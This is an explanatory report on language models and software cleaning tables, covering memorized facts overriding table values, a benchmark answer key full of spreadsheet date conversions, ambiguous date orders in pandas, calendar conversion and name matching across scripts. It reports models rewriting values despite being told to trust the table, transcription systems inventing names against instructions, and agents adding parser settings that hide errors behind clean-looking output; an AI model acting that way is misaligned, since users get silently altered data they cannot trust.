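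The year column gives the clearest test of familiarity. In those 190 rows, it contains three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", where the reference table has one. The middle year is right for 167 films, or 88%. Renaming a film leaves all three years in the cell, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of films with their real names, 18% with word-based names and 13% with syllable names. With invented names, it mostly chose the first year. The other commercial models chose the right year for 171 to 176 films with real names and 24 to 48 with invented names.

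Always taking the middle year would have given 167 right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 173, so for at least six films it chose a correct year that wasn't in the middle, presumably because it had learned when those films came out. When that knowledge didn't help, it didn't default to the middle year. The prompt doesn't specify which of the three years to keep, so choosing the first isn't exactly a reasoning error. But the model still replaced an ambiguous value with a definite one, and the result would look as clean as the correct years in the other table.

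Film identifiers also became harder to repair. The reference table uses IMDb codes, such as tt3316948 for *American Ultra*, but the 190 altered rows use the name from the film's Rotten Tomatoes web address, such as american_ultra. DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the right code for 78 of the 190 real films and for none of the invented ones. No cleaner could have done better with the invented films, because their codes are random. A general fall in scores after renaming can therefore reflect both missing information and a failure to use information that is still there, and only the results for years separate the two cleanly.

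The treatment of commas was less predictable. The number of ratings has thousands separators in the dirty table but not in the reference table, and the numbers are the same in the original and renamed versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed the commas from 2 of 768 numbers in the original table and from 90 in the syllable version. All 90 were in seven of the 50 batches. Joining the batches would produce a column in two formats, even though the same model processed every batch with the same prompt.

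Familiarity mattered less when the cell already contained everything needed for the repair. In a table of beers, the errors were percentage signs after alcohol values and states appended to city names, as in "San Francisco CA". Seven of the eight models did about as well with syllable names as with the real ones. The exception, Qwen3.8-Max, repaired 122 of 127 cities when they had their real names but only 82 when they had syllable names.

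Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the public tables. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several open models the header and ten rows of a table and asked for the next row. They ignored cells that a reader could guess from patterns in the table. The best result on the remaining cells was 32 right out of 375. The four commercial models also repaired the fresh hospital and film records better than the original ones, which would be surprising if they had been reciting the test tables. The models seem to have relied on what they had learned about hospitals and films from other text.

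### Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*

Knowledge from training mostly helped in these tests, because the reference values for the real hospitals and films were usually true. To make the table contradict the facts, Yang and colleagues then put real titles back into some rows of the syllable version of the film table and gave those films the wrong director. For example, both the dirty table and the reference table listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, a 2008 film by Pierre Morel, so a model got that cell right only if it left Kubrick in place.

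The researchers also changed other mentions of the director, so that no other column could supply the true name. Each batch had three such rows and 17 others. A control version of the row kept the assigned director but had an invented title, Drikel Jouiou. The test used 57 films whose directors DeepSeek-V4-Pro could name, and the other models' scores cover only the films in that set whose directors they could also name.

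Each model cleaned the rows under two prompts. The standard prompt told it to correct errors and leave correct cells unchanged, but did not specify whether to follow the table or general knowledge when they conflicted. The second told it to prefer evidence in the table to general knowledge.

| Model | Films it knew | Real director restored: standard prompt | Real director restored: told to trust the table | Director changed for an invented title: standard prompt |
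|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57 | 39 | 12 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57 | 56 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53 | 37 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 | 38 | 35 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Under the standard prompt, the commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of the assigned directors with the real ones. When invented titles replaced the real titles, the models changed far fewer directors, and never to the original film's director. The familiar titles therefore caused most of the rewriting.

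These rewrites aren't obviously mistakes. Kubrick died in 1999, and a human editor who found him listed as the director of a 2008 thriller would probably correct the entry too. Sometimes the reference table is wrong. The public hospital table puts Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, but it is in Sheffield, in Colbert County. Three commercial models corrected some of these cells and lost points for it. Yang and colleagues found a larger problem in a table of medical articles, whose reference dates contain spreadsheet conversions. The results under the standard prompt are best read as a measure of what models do by default when a table conflicts with what they have learned. That default suits a film encyclopedia, but it would corrupt a table of a studio's hypothetical casting plans or one that deliberately contains false values for a test.

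The second prompt removes most of this doubt because it specifies which source takes priority. GPT-6.1-Sol followed it for all 57 films, though with so small a sample its true rate of rewriting could still be as high as about 5%. Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23 of the 57 directors (40%), and the two larger Qwen2.5 models hardly responded to the instruction. Telling a model to trust the table is worth doing, but a user can't assume it will work on a particular model without testing it. Yang and colleagues recommend stating that the table takes priority and including test values that the model should leave unchanged.

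The instruction may also make a model miss real errors if it stops using what it knows, because restoring damaged hospital names and phone numbers took the same kind of knowledge as changing Kubrick back to Morel. A more precise instruction could reduce this risk, for example by allowing the model to complete visibly damaged values but not to replace intact ones.

Models replaced assigned cities much less often than assigned directors. Under the standard prompt, no model restored the real city for more than about 4% of the hospitals or 14% of the breweries, even though the test covered only places that the model could locate. One possible reason is that the researchers gave each hospital and brewery consistent location values, so the state in the row supported the assigned city, while nothing else in a film's row supported the assigned director. Another is that hospitals in different towns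 can share a name, while a film's title and year usually identify it. The rate for directors doesn't apply to all stored facts.

### What the model compares a value with

CoRe's results suggest that, without other instructions, a model often judges correctness by familiar facts and spellings as well as familiar formats. This would explain why a model correctly restores a damaged hospital name but also removes Kubrick as the director of *Taken*. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model restored 13% of the real directors under the standard prompt, while the two larger models restored about 70%. The larger models were also better at repairing real hospital names.

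The researchers didn't examine the models' internal workings, so this account covers only behaviour. The models may also have understood "clean the table" as "make the table true", which is a reasonable reading of a vague request. GPT-6.1-Sol's change from 53 rewrites to none fits that explanation well, but the rewrites other models made after a clear instruction fit it less well.

Models accept a false statement much more often when they only have to answer a question about it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models, including earlier versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. It gave them sentences such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" and then asked who had directed the film. Gus Trikonis directed it. When told to use only the supplied text, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time, even for famous facts. Without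 that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false answer 99% of the time.

Order mattered in that experiment. When Claude answered from its own knowledge before seeing the contradicting sentence, it accepted the sentence for 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of famous ones. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically. Cleaning may be more like this than like answering questions about a document. To answer a question, the model reports a value, but to find errors, it may try to work out what the value should have been. Jeripity Venkata didn't test cleaning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

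Models also seem more likely to fall back on familiar facts when a question takes more reasoning. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) swapped facts in a football database, such as countries' capitals and players' citizenship. They asked 214 questions about the true and altered versions and told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every question that required a single cell, in both versions. On questions that combined several tables, its accuracy was 95% with the true facts and 85% with the altered ones. On questions that also involved steps such as ordering events or comparing dates, its accuracy was 77% and 58%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's gaps were smaller, at about six and five points.

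Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many wrong answers relied on real-world facts instead of the altered values. They didn't measure what each model would have answered without the tables, so some of the gap may have other causes. The results still matter for reconciling records, which often involves following a person or a club through several tables, because an agent that reads each cell faithfully may not stay faithful to the stored values after three more steps.

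### Unfamiliar personal names

CoRe doesn't show that a model will treat an unfamiliar surname as a misspelling of a familiar one. Its tables are in English and mostly about US hospitals, films and breweries, and Yang and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini. The film table contains the names of directors, writers and actors, but the researchers didn't compare them by ethnicity. Damaged names are also a different problem from undamaged names that look odd.

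The closest evidence from 2026 comes from scanned documents. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 18 systems for transcribing typewritten pages from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Systems based on language models made the fewest mistakes overall, and the best got under 2% of the characters wrong on a typical page. But some replaced clearly legible names with the names of other people, and some added names to lists of people. The researchers had told every system that accepted instructions to preserve the spelling and invent nothing.

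Such a mistake barely affects the usual accuracy score, which counts wrong letters, but it could mislead the human rights investigators who use this archive to identify victims. The models also corrected ordinary misspellings inconsistently. One changed "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" as it was. Gardella and colleagues give examples without rates, which doesn't show how often the models replace names or whether they replace unusual names more often than common ones.

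Studies of older texts found similar errors. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), most models modernized the spelling of early printed English with more than 97% accuracy, but a recurring error was modernizing the names of people and places, despite a rule against it. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model correcting scanned text changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The researchers attribute this to the scarcity of Latin phrases, archaic terms and historical names in training text. Modernizing a word is often natural in old documents, so both findings may overstate the risk for a current customer list.

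Models are also likely to be more familiar with some groups' names than with others. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common word is often a single token. "Emily" may be one token, for instance, while "Emilee" takes two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked up first names from Florida's voter register in the token lists of 12 models. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, at least one model had a single token for 47% of the names associated with white voters and 46% of those associated with Asian or Pacific Islander voters, but only 18% of those associated with Black voters. The gap between Black and white voters' names remained after the researchers accounted for the names' frequency and length.

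A model won't necessarily change a name that is split into two pieces, and Nayeem and Rafiei didn't test cleaning. Dasanaike found some evidence against a simple link between rarity and error. When Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred people's ethnicity from their names, it was as accurate for surnames missing from the 2010 US census list as for those on it. It could evidently use the form of a name that was rare or absent in its training data. But inferring where a surname comes from is easier than determining whether a particular family spells it with one n or two.

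A direct test would mix correct but uncommon names from several groups with familiar names of similar length in one table, then count how many of each a model changes. CoRe's method could be adapted with little extra work, since its conflict test already counts changes to values that should stay the same. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

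## Dates: a benchmark whose answer key contains spreadsheet conversions

Rayyan, a standard test of data cleaning, is a table of 1,000 citations of biomedical articles. Like the hospital and film tables, it has a dirty version and a reference version, but in Rayyan most of the reference values that a tool gets credit for matching are wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared the two versions and found 948 cells that differ. Of these, 722 are dates, and one rule accounts for all of them. The dirty table lists the month, the day and a two-digit year, so 1/1/13 means 1 January 2013. The reference table lists the day, the year and a two-digit month, so the same date becomes 1/13/01. That means 13 January 2001 in the usual American order. By the same rule, 2 April 2015 (4/2/15) would become 2/15/04, or 15 February 2004.

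The page numbers have a similar problem. Of the 32 page ranges that differ, 31 have a month name in the reference table. For example, pages 70 to 76, which bibliographies often shorten to 70-6, became Jun-70 (June 1970). Yang and colleagues recognize these patterns as typical of spreadsheet programs, which convert entries that look like dates into dates. Somebody probably opened the reference table in such a program and saved it.

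To find out which version was right, the researchers looked up a sample of the articles in PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature. They accepted a search result only if its title was nearly identical to the article's, and found matches for 152 of the 279 sampled cells.

| Field | Cells that differ | Sampled cells with a match | Reference value fails | Dirty value passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
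| Date (year only) | 722 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| Words with changed characters | 107 | 38 | 38 | not checked |
| Volume or issue (present or absent) | 75 | 46 | 28 | 17 |
| Page range | 32 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Journal number (ISSN) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The reference table had the wrong year for 43 of 44 dates, while the dirty table had the right year for 42. The one correct year in the reference table may be a coincidence. A converted date ends in the month number, so its year comes out right when that number matches the last two digits of the actual year, as in May 2005.

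The check covers only the year, nearly half of the sampled cells had no match, and nobody has documented what the date column records. But the same rule produced all 722 reference dates, so the unmatched ones are unlikely to be much more accurate.

Journal numbers are wrong in both the dirty table and the reference table. In the dirty table, 0003-3022 appears as Mar-22, presumably because a spreadsheet interpreted it as March 3022. In the reference table, it appears as 22-Mar. DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed Mar-22 back to 0003-3022, which matches PubMed. The cell no longer contained all the digits, so the number probably came from the model's training data. The model earned no credit for this repair, and its F1 for the whole table was 0.002.

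### What a high score on Rayyan measures

TabClean, the system that writes cleaning programs, did much better. Wang and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.92 on Rayyan, against 0.36 for the best rival, and counted the table among their largest gains. Yang and colleagues rescored TabClean's published output, leaving out the 150 rows that it had learned from. They found 461 credited repairs, of which 434 (94%) reproduced the date conversion. That leaves 27 other repairs in 850 rows. (The rescored F1 was only 0.71. The published output may come from a different run than the 0.92.)

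TabClean followed its labelled rows. Its guards block changes that the examples don't support, but they can't detect when the examples are wrong. Anyone who reused this program on new references would turn correct dates into incorrect ones, even though the benchmark gives it high precision.

Something similar happens in the tax table, on which TabClean scored 0.99. Wang and colleagues print part of the program for that table, and it strips leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 becomes 627. ZIP codes have five digits, and many in Puerto Rico and New England start with a zero. The reference table uses the short form, so the change counts as a repair.

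Low scores on Rayyan are just as hard to interpret. Two other language-model tools, Cocoon and IterClean, scored 0.00. Wang and colleagues blame narrow rules in Cocoon and over-editing in IterClean. They may be right, but any tool that leaves the correct dates alone misses three-quarters of the supposed errors.

Other researchers have treated these errors as genuine. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) uses Rayyan as a source of naturally occurring errors, which it attributes to merging several databases and to manual entry. Its error rate of 8.62% corresponds to 948 of 11,000 cells. Its goal is to have a language model generate realistic errors, and Rayyan could teach such a model that an ordinary correct date is a typical mistake.

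A rule in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) uses another convention, requiring Rayyan's dates to have a two-digit month, a two-digit day and a year. It would flag 1/1/13 and 1/13/01 because each starts with a single-digit number. It would accept 31/12/13, which has the day first, because it counts digits without checking whether the month exists.

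### Gene names that became dates

Biologists have had trouble with spreadsheet conversions for more than twenty years. Excel interprets the gene name SEPT2 as a date and changes it to 2-Sep without warning. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) covered Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had damaged names. The share was above 20% in *Nature* and several other prominent journals, possibly because their papers come with more and larger files.

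In 2020 the committee that names human genes gave up on getting the software changed and renamed the affected genes. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Mouse genes received new names too, but genes in many other species kept their old names. *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up, ran the gene names of hundreds of species through Excel and found 1,544 that still turned into dates, in 104 groups of organisms.

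Renaming genes doesn't repair old files, and researchers still use the old names. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for restoring damaged names, examined files that journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 files with gene names (35%). The sample is small and covers only one month, but it shows that the renaming hadn't ended the problem.

The tool repaired 22 of the 28 files. The other six contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 and had no second column to identify the gene. MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into Mar-01, so the original name is lost. Excel users have been able to switch off the conversion since 2023, but the setting can't recover names that have already been converted.

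### Day first or month first

The errors in Rayyan's reference dates follow a rule, so a person who knows the rule can reverse them. A date such as 03/04/2024 is harder to interpret because it could mean either March 4 or April 3.

In a 365-day year, 132 dates (36%) are valid in both day-month and month-day order but refer to a different day in each. Each of the twelve months has twelve days numbered 1 to 12, which gives 144 dates, and in 12 of these, such as 5 May, the day equals the month, so the order makes no difference. Reading one of the other 132 in the wrong order shifts it by about four months on average. The result is still a plausible date, so a check for impossible values won't detect the error.

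The remaining 221 dates have a day above 12 and reveal their order, because 25/04/2024 can't have the month first. If all the dates in a column come from one source, one such date is enough to settle the order for the whole column. The chance that a random date fails to reveal it is 144/365, or 39%. For several independent dates, the chance that all of them fail falls quickly:

| Number of dates | Chance that none reveals the order |
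|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

*Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* already used this method in 2003 to read dates in documents. If a text contains 12/31/03, the system treats the month as coming first and reads 01/02/03 as 2 January. If no date in the text reveals the order, it assumes the day comes first.

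The arithmetic assumes that dates are spread evenly over the year, but in many columns they aren't. Monthly reports may all be dated the first of the month, in which case a thousand of them reveal no more than one does. The same is true of a list of visits from the first week of April.

Mixed sources cause a worse problem. Suppose a London clinic sends 1,000 dates with the day first, a Boston clinic sends 1,000 with the month first, and somebody puts them in one column without recording where each came from. About 605 dates from each clinic can be read only one way, but they don't show how to read any other date. About 362 from each clinic will be ambiguous. A program that infers from 25/04/2024 that the whole column has the day first will misread Boston's 362 ambiguous dates.

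The revealing dates show how common each order is. If 90% of them put the day first, reading the ambiguous dates that way will be right about 90% of the time, assuming that both sources have dates spread over the year. The other 10% will be wrong, and nothing in the cell will identify them. A column naming the clinic would solve the problem, because the program could infer the order for each clinic separately, but merging the lists often removes that information.

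### What a date parser does with a mixed column

Agents that clean tables in Python usually use the pandas library. Its date-parsing function, `to_datetime`, reads the month before the day by default.

Until 2023 the function could switch between month-first and day-first partway through a column. *PDEP-4*, a proposal to change the library (Gorelli, 2022), gave the example of a column containing 12-01-2000 and 13-01-2000. The user almost certainly meant 12 and 13 January, but pandas read the first as 1 December and the second as 13 January, without a warning.

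Version 2.0 adopted Gorelli's solution, and the documentation as of 5 December 2026 still describes it. The function infers a format from the first value that isn't blank and applies it to the whole column. If a later value doesn't fit, the program stops with an error, unless the programmer has set `errors="coerce"`, which turns such values into blanks.

This makes the result depend on the order of the rows. Here is how the function should read the same four values with that setting, depending on which comes first:

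| Stored value | If 03/04/2024 comes first | If 25/04/2024 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2024 | 4 March | 3 April |
| 25/04/2024 | blank | 25 April |
| 04/30/2024 | 30 April | blank |
| 06/05/2024 | 5 June | 6 May |

Sorting the table before reading the dates could therefore change what they mean. Gorelli mentioned that the function could infer the format from a random sample of values, but left this out of the proposal.

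In the example of the two clinics, if the first value leads pandas to read the month first, all of Boston's dates will be right. Of London's 1,000 dates, about 605 will become blank, 362 will be wrong and 33 will be right because the day equals the month. The blanks are a serious loss, but they may at least prompt somebody to investigate.

Another setting, `format="mixed"`, infers the format of each value separately. It turns the 605 blanks into correct dates but leaves the 362 wrong dates unchanged. The column then has no gaps and looks clean. The pandas documentation calls this option "risky" and recommends combining it with an explicit choice of day or month first. Even then, pandas will misread the ambiguous dates from one of the clinics.

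The default behaviour, stopping with an error, is the safest of the three. But an agent that has to get its program running can remove the error by adding either setting, and the finished table won't show that it did. Setting `dayfirst=True` isn't fully reliable either, because it only expresses a preference for reading the day first. pandas describes this as a known bug in its format guessing. If the first value is 04/30/2024, the function can still use a month-first format.

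### How language models read ambiguous dates

Unlike a parser, a language model can use clues from the whole list and explain its choice. *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of Korean and English models, prints one answer that shows both abilities, with mixed success. The model had to convert four dates to a single format:

- 12/31/2021 became 2021/12/31
- 31-12-21 became 2021/12/31
- 01/02/2022 became 2022/01/02
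- 02-01-22 became 2022/01/02

The model read the dates with slashes month first and the dates with hyphens day first. That is a reasonable inference, because the first two dates show a different order for each punctuation mark. But the model added a note that the dates with hyphens might refer to a different year and didn't mention that the day and month were uncertain, so a user who relied on the note would check the wrong thing. This is a single answer from an early 2025 model, so it illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how common it is.

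Benchmarks do little to reward models for mentioning that a date is ambiguous. *Date Fragments* (2025) includes the question of what date comes 60 days after 05/01/1225. The answer is 6 March if the day comes first and 30 June if the month does. The scoring instructions accept any valid interpretation, but an answer that states its assumption scores no higher than one that doesn't.

The benchmark in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also has a built-in convention. Each question is written with several date formats in five languages, and the English numeric format puts the day first, so 03/07/2023 means 3 July. A model that reads it the American way, as 7 March, would presumably lose points.

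Accuracy also differed widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67% of the English questions correctly but 41% of those in Hausa, a West African language. Models whose tokenizers broke dates into more awkward pieces did much worse at date arithmetic in Hausa, but this hardly mattered in English. The models were mostly small or old, and the strongest, GPT-4o, did about as well in Hausa (52%) as in English (54%).

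### Dates from other calendars

A date may also belong to a calendar that the cleaner doesn't expect. An Iranian table might record 3 April 2024 as 1403-01-15, because it was the 15th day of the first month of 1403 in the Persian calendar. This has the same shape as the international standard format, so an agent that assumes the Gregorian calendar could take it for a medieval date or a typing error. Older versions of pandas didn't allow years that early, so they stopped with an error or, with `errors="coerce"`, left a blank. The current version has a wider range and should accept 1403, so neither sign of a problem would appear.

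*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka, an Indian calendar. A typical question gave today's date in one calendar and asked for the date ten days later in another. On average, the models answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. This may overstate how well they convert dates, because some questions were yes-or-no and the right answer to those was always yes.

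All six models did worse converting dates into the Gregorian calendar than out of it, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Data cleaning usually requires converting into Gregorian dates, because most canonical date formats use them.

Access to a conversion tool made a large difference. GPT-4o reached 95% when it could write code that called the tool, while o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 59% without it. The same tool had produced the answer key, so the 95% shows that GPT-4o could use the tool correctly. It doesn't show that the tool's calendar matches local practice. Current models are much stronger and routinely write code, so conversion is probably no longer the main difficulty. But every question in SPAN named the calendar, which tables often omit.

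Tools that convert Islamic dates also follow conventions. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a system that answers questions about Islam, converts dates with a library based on the Umm al-Qura calendar, which Saudi Arabia uses. It adds a notice to each answer that the date may differ by region, because the start of a month can depend on local sightings of the moon. A one-day difference would be enough to make two records of the same birth date fail an exact match.

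Japanese official documents often count years within an emperor's era, so 2024 is Reiwa 6. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that leading models and models built mainly for Japanese could handle basic conversions, but most models had trouble with arithmetic and recalling facts in that calendar. Newer tests still leave this area largely unexamined. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a November benchmark of dates and time zones, covers only the Gregorian calendar and leaves others to future work.

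### Errors that show only across rows

Detecting that a column mixes two date orders requires looking at more than one cell. Zhou and colleagues point out that most methods that clean data by prompting a model show it only single rows or small batches, so the model can't detect properties of the whole table. An agent that runs code can examine every row, but it doesn't do so automatically.

In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (early 2025), Bendinelli, Dox and Holz tested whether agents make that choice. They damaged three public tables and gave four models a Python environment in which to find and repair the errors. A separate program trained a prediction model on each repaired table and reported how well it performed.

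In a table of 100,000 hotel bookings, the researchers added 10 to the number of days between booking and arrival, but only for 2016. Each altered number was plausible, so a model could find the change only by comparing years. None of the models found it. They usually started by printing the first few rows and a summary of each column, then checked for problems such as negative numbers. They rarely compared groups of rows.

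When the models found a problem, their repairs were sometimes arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplied the fish consumption figures for some landlocked countries by 0.3 because they appeared too high. In the hotel table, the researchers had deleted 70% of the entries for Portugal in two of the years. Nearly every run filled the gaps with "Other", although Portugal was the most frequent country in the intact year.

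Two data scientists spent up to an hour on each table and also made no improvement on the hotel bookings, so these results don't show that people would have done better. When Gemini 2.0 Flash could use ten times as much text, its improvement on that table rose from 0.08% to 1.90%. Current models work for far longer and would probably find more.

Looking at only the first few rows is especially risky for dates in a merged table, because those rows often all come from the first source. pandas shows five rows by default, and five random dates from one source are enough to reveal whether the day or the month comes first 99% of the time. An agent would therefore see strong evidence for London's convention and no sign that Boston's dates follow further down. A few lines of code can count how many dates in the whole column can only be day first and how many can only be month first. If both counts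 are well above zero, the column probably mixes conventions, and the ambiguous dates need evidence from outside the column.

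## Names across scripts: tests in Devanagari and Malayalam, and an Indian identity-check system

A merged list can mix scripts as well as date orders. An Indian bank may hold a customer's name in Latin letters on one form and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, on another. Software then has to decide whether the two records belong to the same person. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the script alone changes a language model's answer.

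The researchers took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. Each pair joins a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, such as Subhas Chandra Bose and Netaji. They used only pairs for which Wikidata had both names in both scripts, so the Latin spellings are attested. They also checked the pairs by hand. For each true pair, they made a false one using the name of a different person, nearly always someone with the same occupation. Lady Gaga, for instance, is paired with Reese Witherspoon.

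The model then had to answer whether the two names referred to the same person. The question stayed the same while each name appeared in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The researchers used three wordings, and had the letter A mean "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, because some models favour one letter whatever the question. These are the results for questions in Marathi:

| Model | True pairs accepted: both names in Devanagari | True pairs accepted: both in Latin | False pairs rejected: both in Devanagari | False pairs rejected: both in Latin |
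|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% | 35.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Sarvam-M-24B | 75.2% | 82.0% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 91.8% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 34.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B missed more than nine in ten true pairs in Devanagari. Its score in Latin letters was also low, partly because it rarely answered yes in either script when the question was worded "Is A another name of B?" On the other two wordings, it accepted about 11% of true pairs in Devanagari and 48% in Latin. Asking in English helped, but the model still scored lower in Devanagari (28.2%) than in Latin (56.3%).

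Gemma-2-2b has the opposite fault. It accepted nearly every true pair as a match, but also about three-quarters of the false pairs in Devanagari. On a customer list, Qwen2.5-7B would leave most duplicates in place, while Gemma-2-2b would merge records of different people.

Sarvam-M is a version of a Mistral model adapted for Indian languages. Its acceptance of true pairs varied by only about 7 points with the script, against 26 for Mistral-Small. But it accepted a third of the false pairs in Devanagari when the question was in Marathi. With the question in English, it accepted 82.7% of the true pairs in Devanagari and rejected 97.2% of the false ones, the best balance of any model in the study. Some of its advantage over Mistral-Small may be unrelated to Indian languages, because the two models derive from different releases of Mistral-Small.

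The gap also appeared when the researchers repeated the test in Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script, on 374 of the same people. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 5.3% of true pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin letters. With Marathi questions for the same 374 people, it accepted 10.4% in Devanagari and 41.0% in Latin letters. About three-quarters of the Malayalam spellings came from automatic transliteration, which a Malayalam speaker then checked, so some may be correct but rarely seen in print.

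### Ranking and threshold

A model that rejects nearly every true pair may still be able to tell true pairs from false ones. Gopal and colleagues computed a score for each answer by subtracting the model's preference for "no" from its preference for "yes". The model accepts a pair when the score is above zero, so zero acts as the threshold. Here are six pairs with invented scores:

| Pair | Same person? | Score in Latin | Score in Devanagari | Devanagari score plus 4 |
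|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| B | yes | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| C | yes | −1 | −5.5 | −1.5 |
| D | no | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| E | no | −5 | −6 | −2 |
| F | no | −6 | −7 | −3 |

In Latin letters the model accepts A and B. In Devanagari it accepts nothing, because every score falls below zero. Adding 4 to the Devanagari scores makes the model accept A and B again, but not C. Because C now ranks below D, any constant large enough to make the model accept C would make it accept D as well. The change of script lowered all the scores and put C and D in the wrong order, and adding a constant corrects only the first problem.

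AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The invented Latin scores have an AUROC of 1. In Devanagari, the true pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.89.

Qwen2.5-7B's real scores look much like this. In Malayalam, where it accepted 5.3% of true pairs, its AUROC was 0.925. The scores were mostly in the right order, but nearly all were below zero.

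Gopal and colleagues then tried adding a constant, which they chose on one set of Devanagari pairs and tested on 120 others, with the questions in Marathi. Without the constant, the model accepted 5.8% of the true pairs and rejected 99.2% of the false ones. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, was 0.525, barely better than guessing. With the constant, the model accepted 80.8% of the true pairs and rejected 95.0% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.879.

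The researchers also trained a simple classifier, using only names in Latin letters, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. It scored 0.933 on the Devanagari pairs. The constant closed 87% of the gap between the model's own answers and the classifier's, which were the best the researchers could extract from the model, so by this measure a badly placed threshold explains most of the failure.

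The rest is a real loss of discrimination. For the 601 pairs, AUROC was lower in Devanagari than in Latin letters, by 0.037 when the questions were in Marathi and by 0.023 when they were in English. In Malayalam the loss was 0.065. These losses are small compared with the collapse in accepted pairs, but changing the threshold cannot undo them.

The test had as many true pairs as false ones, but true pairs are much rarer on a real list, so most of the pairs the model accepts there could be wrong. With 10 true pairs among 1,000 candidates, for example, it would accept 8 true pairs and about 50 false ones. A company would need to choose the threshold using pairs with about the same proportion of true matches as its own list. It would also need a separate threshold for each script, because one that suits a mostly Latin list will miss more of the customers whose names are in Devanagari.

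The researchers also tried adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it read the second name. The model then accepted 33.5% of true pairs in Devanagari, up from 6.5%, and still rejected 98.5% of false pairs. Shifting the threshold by a constant chosen to keep false acceptances low raised acceptance to 31.2%, so most of the gain again came from moving the threshold. The adjustment helped names in Latin letters just as much, and when the questions were in Marathi, the gap between the scripts didn't shrink at all.

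A classifier with no information about people, using only five simple measures such as how many letters two Devanagari names share, also reached 0.933. Most of the true pairs are longer and shorter versions of one name, so they look alike in any script. When the researchers chose false pairs with more similar names, the letter-based classifier fell to 0.796, while the one that used the language model's internal activity reached 0.908. The model therefore seems to have information beyond spelling. But for the many pairs that differ only by a middle name, a simple string comparison within one script would have done far better than asking Qwen2.5-7B.

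### Why automatic transliteration did not help

An obvious remedy is to convert the Devanagari names to Latin letters before giving them to the models. This might also make the names easier to recognize, because they would be split into fewer tokens. Qwen2.5-7B splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens on average and the usual Latin spelling into 5.7.

Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic transliteration schemes, which cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but didn't reliably improve performance. With English questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.667 on the original Devanagari names, between 0.550 and 0.579 on the transliterated ones, and 0.781 on the attested Latin spellings.

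The schemes reproduced the attested spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names. They do badly because they follow the Devanagari letters faithfully. A Devanagari consonant carries a short "a" unless something marks its absence, and the schemes write this vowel even where speakers leave it out, so Eliot becomes "iliyata". A dot above a letter stands for a nasal sound, which the schemes write as "m", so Indira Gandhi becomes "imdira gamdhi" and Narendra Modi becomes "naremdra modi".

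These differences are tiny by string similarity ("mahatma gamdhi" is 93% similar to the usual spelling), but the model did much worse with them. The researchers didn't test correct but less common Latin spellings, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would cause the same trouble.

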